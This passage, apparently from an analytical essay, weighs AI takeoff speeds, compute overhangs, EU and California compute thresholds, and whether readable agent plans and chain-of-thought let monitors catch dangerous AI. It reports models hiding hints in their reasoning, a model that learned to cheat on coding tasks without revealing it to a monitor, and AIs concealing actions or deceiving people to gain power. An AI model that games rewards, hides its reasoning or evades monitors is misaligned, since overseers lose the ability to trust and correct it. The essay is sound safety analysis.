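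Byrnes's scenario of a small team surprising everyone depends on two premises: that little research remains and that training is cheap. Either could be false while the other is true. If little research remains but training is expensive, only a few large companies could build the system, and they would have investors to satisfy and data centres that governments can find. If training is cheap but hundreds of person-years of research remain, many groups could take part, but the world would see weaker versions first.

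### Would a weaker version come first?

Paul Christiano, who took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, gave the best-known reply to Yudkowsky, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argues that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will build it first. He therefore expects weaker AI to transform the world first.

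Christiano thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading because evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so usefulness could change suddenly as a side effect. AI companies work on usefulness directly, which should make it rise more steadily. He wasn't certain of this, and once put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%.

In the 2021 discussion published by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that forerunners nearly always exist but argued that they have much less effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. No company with 95% of the ideas behind Amazon is worth a tenth as much. Dangerous behaviour could follow the same pattern. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide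 everything might act. If it did, people would see a sudden change in behaviour after only a slight increase in ability.

Historical evidence partly supports both sides. AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that produced large, clear jumps. It had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they are rarer among technological trends in general. Some jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. For example, aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly that far. The first to cross non-stop, in 1919, was much faster than any ship.

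Christiano's argument is weaker for Byrnes's kind of AI than for language models, because it depends on many people wanting the slightly worse version. If language models already do most things well, few customers will pay for a brain-like system that does them badly. But a new system would now face companies and governments that already have very capable AI, so its advantage over them would be smaller than Byrnes might have expected in 2025.

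### The case for a slower climb

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Byrnes that early versions of the new paradigm would be inefficient, so developers would first get it working on very large clusters of chips, perhaps in combination with a language model. He expects a system trained on a large cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

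He also doubts that a simple core means little research is needed. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from the basic idea to today's models took years of work.

Greenblatt estimated that Go programs like AlphaZero improved by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute, but he expects only about 1.2 for AI in general around the level of top human experts. By his figures, a player far beyond the best human is about 5.5 standard deviations above a skilled one. The last column below assumes that reaching the skilled level takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is Byrnes's figure.

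| Gain from ten times the compute | Extra compute needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24× | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 2 standard deviations | 560× | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000× | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

In the first row, a small company could go from skilled to superhuman within months. In the last row, that would take one of the largest training runs in the world. Nobody knows which row would apply to a brain-like system, but Greenblatt thinks a human brain ten times as large might gain about 4 standard deviations, which would support Byrnes's view.

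Another reader of the essay argued that progress would be gradual because evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it first appeared. If there are 20 parts, researchers might find a few, get an AI that is very expensive or no better than an unskilled worker, and then need years to find the rest. A different reader pointed out that engineers copying a finished machine may not find the parts in a helpful order. For example, someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

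Byrnes accepts that a brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but claims that it won't impress anyone during that time because language models will do the same things better. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt replies that this comparison suggests a future Byrnes doesn't predict, in which language models automate much human work and a new paradigm then overtakes people over a year or two, using vast computing resources.

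Greenblatt put the chance of something close to Byrnes's scenario at about 3%. He defined this as a team with fewer than 32 H100s taking an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance to a less extreme jump, equal to at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. A 10% chance is high enough to plan for, and this estimate doesn't depend on Byrnes's theory of the brain.

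### Learning badly before learning well

Seth Herd hopes that people will see an AI learn slowly before any AI learns quickly. Most people think hard about a danger only when it is immediate and obvious, he wrote in reply to Byrnes, and watching a system improve itself might prompt them to. Herd, who worked for years in a laboratory that built detailed models of the cortex, expects that getting the cortex's learning algorithm to work in an AI will take a lot of experimentation. He doubts that a first version would be vastly more efficient than a language model.

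Byrnes replied that the period of bad learning has already lasted decades. Researchers publish brain-like algorithms that solve toy problems, and hardly anyone outside the field pays attention. They are already making these algorithms run efficiently on ordinary chips, so that work won't delay the final stage.

Herd's hope is more realistic for language model agents, because millions of people use them and would notice if one started to learn on the job, even clumsily. The same signs in a brain-like system might appear only in a specialist paper, where someone would have to look for them. A small system that learned an unfamiliar task from far less experience than other methods need would be worth investigating, even if it had no commercial use.

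### The overhang of chips and data centres

If a new algorithm runs well on the chips that companies bought for language models, its developers won't have to wait years for hardware. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, at about one chip each.

On that estimate, a data centre with 100,000 chips could run 100,000 copies as soon as the first one worked. Another reader of his essay argued that the brain's advantage lies in moving information between its connections rather than in raw arithmetic. Using chatbot figures that they hadn't fully checked, they suggested it would take 5,000 chips to match one brain, so the same data centre could run only 20 copies. How dangerous the first few weeks would be depends heavily on which estimate is closer.

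An overhang could also make the new paradigm arrive earlier and more visibly. Suppose the first working version needs a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the 2025 price of roughly $200,000 per lifetime, training it would cost $200 million, which a large AI company could pay but a small group couldn't. If efficiency then tripled every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for today's AI, matching the brain's efficiency would take a little over six years. Byrnes expects this gap to close much faster. He argues that language models went through a long series of improvements largely because they depend on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't need.

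A ban on large training runs wouldn't by itself remove the danger. If factories kept producing chips and researchers kept improving their methods in small experiments, the overhang would grow.

Chips alone wouldn't let an AI act without people. One critic of Byrnes pointed out that an AI that destroyed civilization would lose its electricity within days or weeks, because power stations need constant maintenance. Byrnes answered that a very capable AI with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots could slowly gather more of each, and the critic accepted this for an AI that didn't depend on the grid. They still disagreed about how soon an AI could do without the grid. An AI could do great harm while it still depended on people, for example by breaking into computer systems or by paying people or deceiving them into working for it.

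### What compute thresholds would catch

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| System | Training compute | Compared with the EU threshold |
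|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Twice as much |
| A new scaffold around GPT-4 | None added | No change |
| New algorithm, a thousand times less efficient than the brain | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 30 times as much |
| New algorithm, as efficient as the brain | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3% |
| New algorithm, on Byrnes's estimate | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 0.2% |

A compute threshold works reasonably well for scaled language models, because more training compute usually makes them more capable, but it doesn't account for improvements in scaffolds. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Adding a scaffold uses no training compute. If the underlying model is above the threshold, its developer still has to assess the risks, but a smaller model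 with an excellent scaffold could be exempt.

Greenblatt's inefficient first version of a new algorithm would be well above the threshold, but Byrnes's system would be far below it, so the threshold would miss it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, but it would have to know about the model first. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and Byrnes expects the dangerous period to fall entirely within that stage.

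He is therefore pessimistic about regulation in general, because governments can hardly forbid researchers to test small models and publish the results. He also worries that campaigns against language models may help people who want to replace them with something more dangerous. Knowing where the large data centres are would be only slightly useful if he is right about compute, but it could provide most of the warning anyone gets if he is wrong.

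### Plans written in English

Language model agents might give a warning that compute thresholds can't, because people can read their plans. Herd and the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini each made this argument in 2023. Agents at the time stored their goals, observations and plans as sentences, so if one started planning to gain power, a person or a weaker AI could read the plan and stop the agent.

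Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried to show how much this might matter. They began with an earlier estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had broken the risk of catastrophe from misaligned general AI into four conditions:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

The third number is the chance that an AI's attempts to gain power grow until people permanently lose control. In their more optimistic example, readable plans help to cut it to 0.04. With the other numbers unchanged, the total falls to 1%. They also thought it would be easier to give language agents the right goals, which reduced the first two numbers and brought the total to 0.05%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how heavily the argument relies on the agent actually following its written plan.

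Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that a hint in the prompt could sway a model's answer, and that the model could then justify that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't make these errors when they tried similar prompts on it.

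Later evidence undermines that reply. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave newer reasoning models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Real agents also read emails and web pages that contain other people's suggestions, so developers can't assume prompts will be unbiased.

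Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten steps of reasoning, and each has a 25% chance of revealing it. If those chances are independent, the monitor has a 94% chance of seeing at least one sign. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their intentions when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning. Reading the reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal a complicated attack than a small bias in one answer.

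The calculation fails if a model has learned to hide the whole plan, and training can teach it that. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalized the monitored model for thoughts about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing them down.

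Agents have also changed since 2023 in ways that weaken the original argument. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed the language model wouldn't know its outputs were controlling an agent, but companies can now train models inside the scaffolds they will use. Much of the planning has moved from files that anyone can inspect into reasoning that companies often keep from outsiders. The shorthand GPT-6 Astra invented for the ARC-AGI-3 games was harmless, but it shows that the notes that help a model most may not be the easiest for people to read.

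Written reasoning is still worth protecting, because a monitor that catches most dangerous plans is far better than none. Herd warned in 2025 that developers could easily lose it if they decided that keeping reasoning readable reduced performance too much. A system like LeCun's or Byrnes's might never produce written reasoning. LeWorldModel plans with lists of 192 numbers instead of sentences a person could read.
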